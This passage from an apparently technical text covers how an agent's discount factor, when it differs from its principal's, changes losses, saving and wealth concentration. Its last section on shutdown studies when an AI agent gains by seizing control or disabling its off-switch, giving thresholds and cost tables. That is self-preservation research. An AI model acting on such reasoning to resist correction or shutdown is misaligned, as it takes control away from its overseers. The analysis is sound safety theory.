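The two options have equal value at the switch point, so a principal whose discount factor is just above it prefers the upgrade only slightly, even though the agent's behaviour changes all at once. Her loss grows as her discount factor rises, reaching 4.4% of her best policy's value at γP = 0.995 and 8.2% at 0.999. How often the agent acts differently from how she would have acted is therefore a poor measure of how much she loses from the mismatch.

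The loss also stays small when it matters little which state the agent ends up in. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), looked for features of a problem that limit the loss when the model is accurate. One is the gap between the values of the best and worst states under the agent's policy and discount factor, written κ. Another is how much an action can change the probabilities of the next state. Lefebvre and Durand set out the resulting bound, which is zero if actions have no influence on the next state. If an action can determine it completely, the loss is at most

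κ(γP − γA)/(1 − γP)

In the machine example, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the best state, an upgraded machine, at 110 and the worst, the old machine, at 100, so κ is 10. With γP = 0.995, the bound on the principal's loss is also 10, compared with the general ceiling of 110. The actual loss is 9.2.

In randomly generated problems, states tend to have similar values because the process soon moves from any state to any other. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states and two actions each, and evaluated the agents at each problem's Blackwell threshold. Even agents with very short horizons lost only a few percent of the optimal value on average. Losses can be larger in problems that people design. In a grid world in *Reward Tweaking*, each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal, except in a puddle, where the penalty is 0.5. An agent with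 a discount factor below about 0.7 settles in the puddle and receives a total penalty of 11, compared with 6.5 for the shortest route to the goal.

### When the agent's model is wrong

So far the agent has known exactly how the world works. If it has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, a lower discount factor has a benefit as well as a cost. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound with one term for each. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has n observations of what follows each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from using a discount factor γA no higher than γP is at most

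Rmax(HP − HA) + 2Rmax × HA² × ε, where ε = √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γA for some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the ceiling on the cost of the mismatch, and it falls to zero as γA approaches γP. The second is the cost of estimation error, and it grows with the agent's horizon.

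The second term grows with the square of the horizon because the horizon affects it in two ways. The effect of a wrong probability is proportional to the value of the states it concerns, which can be as large as Rmax × HA, and the agent relies on such probabilities at each of the roughly HA steps it looks ahead. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that in a more modern kind of learned model, errors in predicting the next state can also make the error in total reward grow quadratically with the horizon, while errors in predicting the reward make it grow only linearly.

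If ε is fixed, each extra step in the agent's horizon lowers the first term by Rmax and raises the second by about 4Rmax × HA × ε. These changes are equal at HA = 1/(4ε), which is the best horizon for the agent unless the principal's own horizon is shorter. If her horizon is 100 steps and ε is 0.01, the agent's best horizon is 25 steps, or γA = 0.96. Because ε shrinks as 1/√n, the developer needs four times as much data to justify doubling the agent's horizon.

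When γA is above γP, both terms of the bound rise with γA. Under this bound, estimation error can therefore make it worthwhile to have an agent that is less patient than its principal, but never one that is more patient.

A larger Π adds to the effect because it gives the planner more ways to overfit. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from Π. For example, if a policy is optimal at 0.99 in some world, it is also optimal at 0.995 in a slower version of that world where nothing changes on about half of the steps. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal in some world when the discount factor is high.

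The formula is a poor guide to how patient an agent should be. With ten states, two actions, all 1,024 policies possible and δ = 0.05, reaching an ε of 0.01 takes about 68,000 observations of every action in every state. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bound to random MDPs of this size and found that it supported using the principal's own factor of 0.99 only above about 900,000 observations. Real planners do well with far fewer observations. The theory explains the direction of the effect, but a developer has to find its size by experiment.

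### The discount factor as a regulariser

Lowering γ works as a regulariser, a technique that keeps a model from fitting noise. Researchers have shown that it is equivalent to several other regularisers.

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that it has the same effect as adding imaginary data. Suppose the principal's factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.95. The agent chooses the same policy as one that plans with 0.99 but believes that, about 4% of the time, the world jumps to a random state whatever it does. The jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't affect the choice. The other 96% of the time counts as usual, and 0.96 × 0.99 is 0.95. If the agent has seen an action's outcome 100 times, this belief is like adding about four imaginary outcomes, spread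 evenly over all states. (The equivalence with such added data is exact only if the agent has tried a given action equally often in every state.)

This also shows why a discount factor chosen when data were scarce can do harm later. If the discount factor stays fixed, the imaginary data grow along with the real data, so they don't lose influence as a fixed number of imaginary observations would. At 10,000 real observations there are about 420 imaginary ones, and they distort the agent's plans as much as the four did before.

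Hu and colleagues interpret the same arithmetic as pessimism. An agent with the lower γ plans as if an adversary could choose the next state 4% of the time. For agents that learn values directly, without a model of transitions, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ is equivalent to penalizing the squares of the estimated values. The penalty is stronger for states that appear more often in the data, and it doesn't apply to states that never appear. In their experiments, lowering γ helped most when the agent had little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process moved slowly from one part of the state space to another.

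### Experiments with shorter horizons

Petrik and Scherrer found a large effect in Tetris. The score is the number of lines removed, and a line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural discount factor is 1. Training with that factor produced a player that removed about 4,000 lines per game. Training with factors between 0.84 and 0.88, a horizon of only six to eight steps, produced one that removed slightly more than 20,000. Petrik and Scherrer doubted that the general error bounds could explain such a large gain, because the bounds are loose. They suggested instead that shortening the horizon removes more error than reward, because rewards in Tetris are infrequent, with a line taking 2.5 pieces on average to complete, while errors in the estimated values affect every move.

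Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 random trajectories of ten steps, and planned with eleven discount factors between 0 and 0.99. The loss was lowest at an intermediate discount factor and rose on either side. The best factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the amount of data. This corresponds to a planning horizon of less than three steps, while the principal's horizon is 100 steps.

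No single discount factor was best for every amount of data, but the developer can find a good one by cross-validation, which means planning with part of the data and testing the policy in a model built from the rest. Across 10,000 random MDPs, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor for each amount of data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent's model improves with each task, so the agent should gradually lengthen its horizon.

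Hu and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots, including a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a one-legged hopper. The agents learned *offline*, using only a fixed set of recordings. Each dataset had 50 trajectories of medium quality and up to 100 fragments of random movement. The table shows the scores of TD3+BC, a standard algorithm, on a scale from roughly 0 to 100.

| Random fragments added | Walker, γ = 0.99 | Walker, γ = 0.95 | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 |
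|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 47.9 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 |

With clean data, the shorter horizon lowered the walker's score by about ten points. With 50 or more random fragments, the agent with the longer horizon could barely move, while the agent with the shorter one did almost as well as it had with clean data. On a third robot, halfcheetah, the discount factor made little difference to this algorithm. The best discount factor also depended on the amount of data, and it rose as Hu and colleagues added more medium-quality trajectories. Each result is an average over only three runs, but the gaps for the walker and hopper are much too large for chance to explain.

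Noisy observations can have a similar effect. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. The highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best when the agents could observe the cart and pole exactly. Lower discount factors could do better when there was a little noise, but with a lot of noise, no agent learned the task at any discount factor.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, there is no reason to make an agent impatient once data are plentiful. But Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that long horizons can still be a problem even then. They trained offline agents for four difficult robot tasks on up to one billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. All four standard methods failed completely at the hardest task, moving eight cubes, and using models up to 35 times larger didn't fix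 this.

Park and colleagues blame the way such agents learn values. Each estimate relies on the estimate for the next state, so errors build up along the chain. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, an agent that updated its estimates one step at a time got worse sooner than one that added up 64 steps of actual rewards before relying on an estimate. Neither agent discounted future rewards. Adding up more rewards shortens the chain of estimates without changing the discount factor, so the agent can stay as patient as the principal. Where this works, the developer has less reason to make the agent impatient.

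Newer results also show cases where a higher discount factor helps. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that every offline agent it compared did poorly on long two-cube tasks at γ = 0.99 and improved at 0.999. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. With the same model, the planner succeeded 98% of the time at both distances when it used a learned estimate of how long each goal would take to reach. This suggests that the drop was not mainly caused by model error building up over the longer horizon. Model error still mattered, however, since the learned estimate did worse than a simpler one when paired with another, less accurate model.

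A developer can also let the horizon vary by state. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to set a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The factor tends to be lower where the next step is a poor guide to longer-term results. On a simulated humanoid, this method scored 6,908, compared with 5,371 for a fixed factor. A simpler method, which chose the discount factors that made the agent's value predictions most accurate, scored 616. Its average factor was 0.9, the lowest it could choose, in all three environments tested. The near future is easier to predict than the distant future, so tuning for accurate predictions can unintentionally make an agent impatient.

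More data can't make up for a horizon that is too short for the task. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs a task where a greedy action earns 1 at every step, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. A learner that counts rewards only over a fixed window ending before the penalty will take the greedy action every time, even with unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm. With eleven greedy steps and a penalty of 100, it ends at −89, while never taking the action would have earned 0. A sufficiently impatient agent would make the same choice, although a low discount factor is not quite the same as a cut-off window.

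### Where the limits stop applying

Nidadala and Guthi can increase the loss without limit by increasing the penalty. This doesn't contradict the ceiling, which is proportional to the range of possible rewards. If the lowest reward is below zero, the formulas still hold with Rmax replaced by the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. If the range is unlimited, as it can be when an agent reinvests wealth that compounds, the loss has no ceiling.

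The formulas also leave out the principal's control over the agent. Normally she can replace the agent or change its discount factor once she notices the mismatch, so she loses only what builds up before then. An agent that can prevent this makes the loss permanent. It also takes away her control, which she may value but the rewards may not include.

She could include it by giving a very low reward to any state in which she has lost control, but this also raises the maximum she can lose. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and she scores each step without control at −1,000. The range is now 1,001. A 10% difference in discount rates can still lose her about 7% of the maximum, which is now about 70 times as much as she could ever have earned from the ordinary rewards.

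## Why a more patient agent saves and accumulates more

The limits in the last chapter don't apply to a fund that earns interest, because it can always wait and pay out more later. Suppose unspent wealth grows by a factor of 1+g at each step, and every dollar the fund pays out is worth the same to the principal, however many it pays out at once. Economists call this *linear utility*. After t steps, an unspent dollar becomes (1+g)^t dollars, each weighted by γ^t, so paying them out is worth (γ(1+g))^t.

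If γ(1+g) is below 1, this value shrinks with each step of waiting, and the best plan is to spend everything now. If it is above 1, waiting one more step is always better. The *growth threshold* is γ = 1/(1+g), or about 0.9804 when wealth grows by 2% per step. A principal with a discount factor of 0.98 therefore wants to spend the money at once, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.981 postpones spending forever.

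### An agent with no best plan

This agent has no optimal plan. Spending at step 100 is worse than spending at step 101, which is worse than spending at step 102, and so on, but never spending is worth nothing, which is the worst result. What the agent does depends on its software. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead will plan to spend everything at the fiftieth step. At each new step, it postpones the spending by one more step, so it never spends anything.

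The principal then loses everything, although the two discount factors differ by only 0.001. If rewards had a maximum, a mismatch of this size could make her lose at most 3.6% of the most she could get. Without a maximum, the agent can always find a later reward large enough to outweigh its delay.

A deadline limits the principal's loss. If the fund must close after 100 steps, the agent spends everything at the last step. The principal values each dollar at 0.9996^100, or about 0.96, so she loses about 4%. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, she loses 33%.

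### Spending a fixed share of wealth

Most spending has diminishing returns, so linear utility describes it poorly. A foundation usually funds its best projects first, so the tenth million it pays out in a year does less good than the first. A common way to represent this is *logarithmic utility*, in which each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. Spending nothing is then infinitely bad, so even a very patient decision maker spends something in every period.

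Let c be her spending in this period and c′ her spending in the next. An extra dollar spent now is worth 1/c to her. If she saves it instead, it becomes 1+g dollars next period, each worth γ/c′ to her today. Under the best plan she can't gain by moving a dollar either way, so the two values are equal and c′ = γ(1+g)c. Spending in period t is therefore c × (γ(1+g))^t, and she has to set aside γ^t × c today to pay for it. These amounts add up to c/(1−γ), which must equal her wealth, so in each period she spends the share 1−γ of her wealth, whatever the return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes her richer, and with logarithmic utility these two effects on current spending cancel out.

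Suppose γP is 0.96 and γA is 0.98. The principal wants to spend 4% of the fund each period, and the agent spends 2%. The table tracks a $100 million fund that earns 3% per period.

| Period | Fund under her plan ($ million) | Fund under the agent | Spending under her plan | Spending by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 34 | 68 | 137 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 32 | 255 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

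The agent at first spends half as much as the principal wants, but after about 34 periods it spends more than she planned. After 100 periods the fund is 7.9 times as large as she intended. She wanted the fund to shrink slowly, but it grows, so a board that judged the agent by the size of the endowment would be very pleased with it.

### What the principal loses by saving too much or too little

The loss is easiest to calculate in continuous time, where g is the growth rate and a decision maker with logarithmic utility spends wealth at the rate ρ. If the agent spends a share s of the fund per unit of time, the fund grows at the rate g − s. Starting from wealth W, this is worth

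∫ e^(−ρP t) ln(s W e^((g−s)t)) dt = ln(sW)/ρP + (g − s)/ρP²

to the principal. The value is highest at s = ρP, which is her own plan. The agent spends at the rate ρA instead. Subtracting the second value from the first and writing x for ρA/ρP gives a loss of

(x − 1 − ln x)/ρP

This utility loss is easier to interpret as an equivalent cut in spending. If spending under her own plan were lower by a share L at every moment, she would lose −ln(1−L)/ρP in utility. Setting the two losses equal gives L = 1 − x e^(1−x).

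| Agent's patience relative to the principal's (ρP/ρA) | Equivalent cut in lifetime spending |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% |
| 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 75% |

A small mismatch between the agent's patience and the principal's does little harm, because the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. When the mismatch is large, the loss is greater if the agent is too impatient than if it is too patient, whereas with bounded rewards the reverse was true. The impatient agent runs the fund down until almost nothing is left for later periods, and logarithmic utility penalizes very low spending severely. The patient agent spends less than the principal would like at first, but the money it saves eventually pays for more spending than she had planned.

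So too much patience does less harm than too little in this example, but only if we compare errors by ratio. Suppose instead that a developer knows γP is 0.96 but may set the agent's discount factor 0.02 too high or too low. The principal loses 18% with an agent at 0.98 but only about 9.5% with one at 0.94, because 0.98 doubles her horizon of 25 periods while 0.94 shortens it only to about 17. A developer with errors like these would do better to aim slightly below 0.96.

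Replacing the agent early doesn't change which error harms the principal less, even though a more patient agent leaves her more money to use. If she takes over after T periods, both utility losses shrink by the same factor, 1 − γP^T. With γP = 0.96 and T = 10, she loses about 6% with an agent twice as patient as she is and about 10% with one half as patient.

This assumes that she gets the money back. If the fund closes, a thief empties it, or the agent refuses to hand it over, the savings are worth nothing to her. The power-seeking theorems in the next chapter bear on the case where the agent refuses.

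### How the result depends on the curvature of utility

Linear and logarithmic utility belong to a family with one parameter, the *curvature* c. Doubling spending divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^c, so c is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the best spending rate for the whole family:

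spending rate = (ρ − (1−c)g)/c

When ρ is at or below (1−c)g, no optimal plan exists, because for any plan the agent would prefer one that spends more slowly. With linear utility (c = 0), this threshold is g, the growth threshold again. The threshold falls as the curvature c rises. Once c is at least 1, any decision maker with a positive discount rate has an optimal plan, as long as the return isn't negative.

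Trammell also calculates what share of its budget a household would give up to avoid spending at a rate suited to someone else's patience. For c = 1, this share is 1 − x e^(1−x), as above. The table uses the general formula for a fund that grows by 5% a year and a principal with a 4% discount rate.

| Curvature | Loss if the agent is twice as patient | Loss if the agent is half as patient |
|---|---|---|
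| 0.5 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 18% | 26% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% |

At a curvature of 0.5 the threshold is 2.5%, so an agent with a discount rate of 2% never spends. The safer error therefore depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. A fund that pays for food or medicine for a fixed group of people probably has high curvature, because a year with no money would be a disaster, while twice as much would help only somewhat. A fund that could buy any number of equally good projects has curvature close to zero, so a patient agent could keep the money for ever.

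### The most patient owner ends up with the capital

The agent's fund outgrew the principal's plan because the agent saved more, not because it earned a higher return. Differences in patience have the same effect when wealth belongs to separate owners. Suppose one owner has a discount factor of 0.98 and 1% of all wealth, while everyone else has a discount factor of 0.96. All have logarithmic utility and earn the same return. The patient owner's wealth relative to the others' combined wealth grows by a factor of 0.98/0.96 per period. The patient owner has half of all wealth after about 223 periods and 99% after about 446.

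*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) shows that a family keeps saving, and its spending rises, if its discount rate is below the interest rate. If its discount rate is higher than the interest rate, the family runs down its capital and borrows as much as it can, and its spending falls towards the minimum needed to stay alive. Ramsey then imagined a country of families who live for ever and differ in their discount rates. Once the economy has settled down, spending no longer rises or falls, so each family must have reached one of the two extremes. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level", where bliss is the income at which more money no longer adds anything.

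The division is even sharper in later models, which have no such point of satisfaction. *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* (Suen, 2012) explains why. A person keeps a constant, positive amount of wealth only if the interest rate equals his discount rate. There is just one interest rate, so people with different discount rates can't all do this. The most patient keep saving, which makes capital more plentiful and lowers its return, until the interest rate falls to their discount rate. Everyone else is then too impatient to hold on to any wealth.

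*On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) compares two proven versions of Ramsey's conjecture. In Truman Bewley's version, from 1982, the most patient end up with all the capital and everyone else's consumption falls towards zero. In Robert Becker's version, from 1980, people cannot go into debt, and the impatient end up owning nothing but still live on their wages.

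There is some evidence of the same tendency in people. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues measured the patience of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real payments and compared it with official records of their wealth. More patient people tended to be richer, even after controlling for education, income and their parents' wealth. The association is large, but far weaker than it would be if one group owned everything.

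### Patience against accuracy

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked whether markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. They found that in any *Pareto-optimal* allocation, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive, meaning that their consumption does not dwindle to zero.

The argument is short when everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose trader 1 is more patient than trader 2, so their discount factors satisfy γ1 > γ2. A Pareto-optimal allocation maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, so at every date an extra dollar must add the same amount to this sum whoever gets it. Because trader 2 discounts later dates more heavily, the value of an extra dollar to trader 2 before discounting, divided by its value to trader 1, must grow in proportion to (γ1/γ2)^t. Trader 1 can't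 consume more than the whole economy produces, so an extra dollar always keeps some minimum value to trader 1. Its value to trader 2 must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if trader 2's consumption falls to zero. This result doesn't depend on the traders' attitudes to risk, as long as the economy's total output stays within fixed limits.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) defines a *survival index* for traders whose beliefs also differ, in a world where the same random draw repeats independently. A trader's index is the logarithm of their discount factor minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. The penalty is the relative entropy, which is the average of ln(true probability/believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes.

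Suppose a fair coin decides which of two assets pays out. One trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and knows that the coin is fair. A second has a discount factor of 0.98 and thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. The second trader's penalty for this error is 0.0204, so his index is −0.0406, just above the first trader's −0.0408. He slowly takes over the market, and prices come to reflect a 60% chance of heads. Doubling the horizon is enough to make up for quite a serious error, so an agent's great wealth is weak evidence that its beliefs are right.

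### When the patient don't take over

The survival result requires *complete markets*, in which people can trade claims on every future date and event. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, where two traders have the same discount factor. One knows that the asset returns 2 for every 1 invested, and the other wrongly expects 3. The optimist saves more because of this mistake. The accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from one half at the first date to 2.5% at the tenth, and he can't bet against the optimist because no asset lets him do so. An artificial agent that overestimates returns could likewise save too much even if its discount factor is exactly right. (With logarithmic utility it would not, since the return does not affect the share it spends.)

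If the economy grows without limit, the curvature of utility also matters. An owner with high curvature wants smooth spending, so he saves less now when he expects to be richer later. Each owner's discount rate is added to the product of his curvature and the growth rate, and the owner with the lowest sum takes over. In an economy growing by 2% a year, an owner with a discount rate of 4% and a curvature of 0.5 has a sum of 5%. A more patient rival with a discount rate of 2% and a curvature of 2 has a sum of 6%, and falls behind.

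Progressive taxes can also stop the concentration of wealth. In earlier work that Suen lists, they let several groups keep their wealth, because a family's after-tax return falls as it gets richer. Each family stops saving once that return equals its own discount rate. Suen adds a case where people like owning wealth for its own sake, so they hold some even when the interest rate is below their discount rate. In the newest of these models, *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025), people without capital keep joining the economy. Less patient people can then own capital in the long run. If only the most patient own capital, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can change the economy so that others own some too.

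Ranking people who overvalue the present requires accounting for that bias as well as their discount factor. Drugeon and Wigniolle give every delayed reward an extra weight β, in addition to the usual per-period discount factor δ. With logarithmic utility, such a person spends a share (1−δ)/(1−δ+βδ) of wealth each period, and whoever spends the smallest share ends up with all the wealth. Someone with δ = 0.98 and β = 0.5 spends 3.9%, and so loses out to someone with δ = 0.97 and no present bias, who spends 3%.

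Patience can be a weakness if others can make threats. In *Evolution of Impatience*, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) model farmers who grow wheat and sheriffs who demand a share of it. A farmer who refuses faces punishment later. A patient farmer cares more about that punishment, so a sheriff can demand more from him. In one version of the model, the demand is proportional to the square of the farmer's discount factor, so a farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 hands over a quarter as much wheat as one with a discount factor of 1. Impatient farmers also invest less and grow less wheat, but under some conditions they still make up a lasting part of the population.

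### Patient and impatient funders of the same cause

Owners in these models spend their money on themselves, but foundations often pay for the same things as other funders, such as research on one disease, so each benefits from what the others spend. Funders also differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Of 377 respondents, 44% did not discount the future just because it comes later, and 10% discounted it for that reason by 5% a year or more.

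In one model, two funders pay for one public good, and its value each year depends on their total spending. If both commit to a spending schedule at the start, then in the only equilibrium the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. This holds however small the difference in patience is. From the patient funder's point of view, the impatient funder already spends too much in the early years, so his own dollars do more good later.

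If two funders have equal budgets, logarithmic utility, and discount rates of 4% and 2%, the patient funder takes over from the impatient one after about 27 years. If the impatient funder can move first, she spends faster because she knows the other will pay for the later years whatever she does. Her money then runs out after about 20 years, and total spending drops by 39% that day. When the funders can respond to each other continuously, many equilibria are possible, including some that both would prefer and that a contract could secure. But only the 20-year pattern is also the limit of play in games with a fixed end, as that end moves further away.

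Suppose the patient funder is an artificial agent whose principal is as impatient as the other funder. Alone, the agent would have spent 2% of the principal's fund a year instead of 4%. With the other funder present, it spends nothing for 20 years. The principal's loss is still equivalent to 18% of her fund, as before, because the other funder foresees the agent's plan and spends more in the meantime. She would lose more if the other funder did not adjust.

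The opposite mismatch, an agent less patient than its principal, can be far worse. Suppose the principal's discount rate is 2%, her fund holds 1% of the money for a cause, and the other funders spend a steady 4% of theirs each year. As their money runs down, an extra dollar does more good. By her measure, each dollar she saves gains 2% a year in value, the difference between the others' 4% spending rate and her discount rate. Her best plan is to spend nothing for about 115 years. An impatient agent that spends 4% a year from the start achieves only a tenth as much by her measure, and even less if her fund is smaller relative to the others.

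Trammell proves a general result of this kind about laws that force foundations to spend, such as the American rule that they pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. As a patient funder's share of the money shrinks towards zero, a minimum spending rate at or above the rate he prefers harms him almost as much as losing his whole budget. A maximum spending rate never harms an impatient funder nearly that much.

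A patient funder may delay spending even on things like education, whose benefits come mostly in the future, because money he keeps in the fund can pay for more education later. If an impatient funder is indifferent between one school today and two schools in twenty years, a more patient one will prefer the two schools. Trammell shows that the split between early and late funders holds for many kinds of delayed benefit when both commit to their spending schedules in advance, and he argues that it can hold even for work that lowers the risk of human extinction. In his main model, the return is safe and constant, and the funders know each other's preferences. A patient funder who doubts that the money will be safe for 115 years, or that anyone will still need it then, has good reason to start spending sooner.

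## Patience and resistance to being shut down

If the foundation's head wants her fund back from a patient agent, the agent may have a reason to refuse. A simpler case is an agent with discount factor γ that earns 1 per step and expects someone to switch it off in ten steps. Preventing this would let it earn 1 per step from step 10 onwards, which is worth γ^10 + γ^11 + … = γ^10/(1−γ) to it today. This is the most it would give up now to stay in operation.

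| γ | Most the agent would give up | Share of the value of running for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.995 | 190 | 95% |
| 0.999 | 990 | 99% |

If an agent earns a constant reward at every step, raising its discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases 26-fold the amount of reward it would give up to avoid being shut down at step 10. Its horizon becomes ten times as long, and the ten-step delay reduces the value by only 10% instead of 65%. Patience strengthens a preference for being shut down just as much. An agent that loses 1 at every step would give up as much as 90 at γ = 0.99 to be off from step 10 onwards.

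A principal with the same reward function also loses these earnings when she switches the agent off, so she will normally do so only to replace it with something better. If the agent counts its successor's rewards too, it loses only the difference between the two plans, measured at its own discount factor. For example, the head of the foundation, with γP = 0.96, might take the fund back from an agent with γA = 0.98 and start spending 4% a year instead of 2%. With logarithmic utility, the agent would sacrifice up to 26% of the fund to prevent this, while an agent half as patient as she is would sacrifice up to 18%. These are the last chapter's figures with the roles exchanged. The patient agent has more reason to resist correction, even though its plan costs her less than the impatient agent's.

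### When removing the off-switch pays

A constant chance that a process ends works like a lower discount factor, as long as the agent can't affect it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that can. It earns 1 per step, and at each step there is a probability p that humans shut it down for good. The agent can instead use one step to seize control. It earns nothing in that step and pays a cost C, but nobody can ever shut it down afterwards. The two policies are worth

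complying: 1/(1 − γ(1−p))

resisting: γ/(1−γ) − C

If C is zero, the two values are equal when (1−γ)² = pγ². Taking square roots gives (1−γ)/γ = √p, so resisting pays when

γ > 1/(1+√p)

With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, resisting is worth more than complying when the agent's discount factor γ is above about 0.91. At γ = 0.90, complying is worth 9.17 and resisting 9.00; at γ = 0.95, the values are 16.8 and 19.0. A principal with γ = 0.90 who imagines herself in the agent's place would conclude that seizing control isn't worth losing one step's work, but an agent with γ = 0.95 would gain 13% by doing it.

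The horizon at the threshold is 1 + 1/√p, or 11 steps in this example, although a compliant agent would run for 100 steps on average. Making shutdown a hundred times less likely lengthens this horizon only to 101 steps. The next table gives the highest cost C at which the agent still gains by resisting.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Threshold for γ when C = 0 | Highest cost at γ = 0.95 | At γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
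|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.760 | 12.1 | 89.8 | 989 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 2.2 | 48.7 | 908 |
| 0.1% | 0.969 | never pays | 8.0 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 0.990 | never pays | never pays | 89.8 |

Complying is never worth more than 1/p, the number of steps a compliant agent can expect to run, however patient the agent is. But the value of running forever grows without limit as γ approaches 1. So for any fixed penalty for resisting and any fixed risk of shutdown, an agent with γ close enough to 1 will resist.

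The threshold depends heavily on the agent earning nothing during the step in which it disables the switch. If the agent could keep working during that step, and C were zero, it would gain by resisting at every discount factor above zero.

Saklakov also assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which matters a lot for moderately patient agents and much less for very patient ones. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, with p at 1% and no other penalty, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would need an 88% chance of success before it tried. An agent at 0.99 would need 51%, and one at 0.999 only 9%.

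In practice, p would not stay fixed either, since people who suspected the agent would be quicker to switch it off. Saklakov treats this as a game and argues that if the agent would lose nothing by seizing control, humans who know this will strike first, so no stable peace is possible. But humans may not know this if the agent discounts the future differently than they do. A principal who assumes that the agent shares her discount factor of 0.90 will expect it to comply, and so will leave it running.

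The model represents an aligned agent by making C enormous, which is why such an agent never resists. The table suggests that, at a 1% risk, a one-off penalty of 50 is just enough to deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but deterring one with a factor of 0.999 would take a penalty eighteen times as large.

### Thornley's theorem on patience

Saklakov's result depends on a particular pattern of rewards and a constant discount factor. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves without either assumption that patience makes an agent willing to accept losses to influence its shutdown. He writes each possible future as a list of numbers that measure how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. In the future ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent scores 6, then 2, and then shuts down because someone presses the shutdown button.

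His Third Theorem has three main conditions:

- *Minimal Patience*: in at least one case, the agent would accept a loss of e at an earlier step in return for a gain of ke at a later one, and would refuse a gain of e at the earlier step if it cost le at the later one. Here e is positive, and k and l say how many units of later utility it trades for one unit now.
- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
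- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

Two background conditions simplify the proof. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else it could choose, and it is indifferent between futures with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

Now compare four futures. In *Continue*, the agent keeps running through both the earlier and the later step. *Stop* is identical until just before the later step, when someone presses the button. *Invest* is Continue with e less at the earlier step and ke more at the later one. *Borrow* is Continue with e more at the earlier step and le less at the later one. By Minimal Patience, the agent prefers Invest to Continue and Continue to Borrow. Completeness leaves three cases:

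1. The agent prefers Continue to Stop. Since it prefers Invest to Continue, by Transitivity it prefers Invest to Stop. It would give up e at the earlier step to avoid the later shutdown.
2. The agent prefers Stop to Continue. Since it prefers Continue to Borrow, it prefers Stop to Borrow. It would forgo e at the earlier step to bring the shutdown about.
3. The agent is indifferent between Continue and Stop. Then both conclusions follow.

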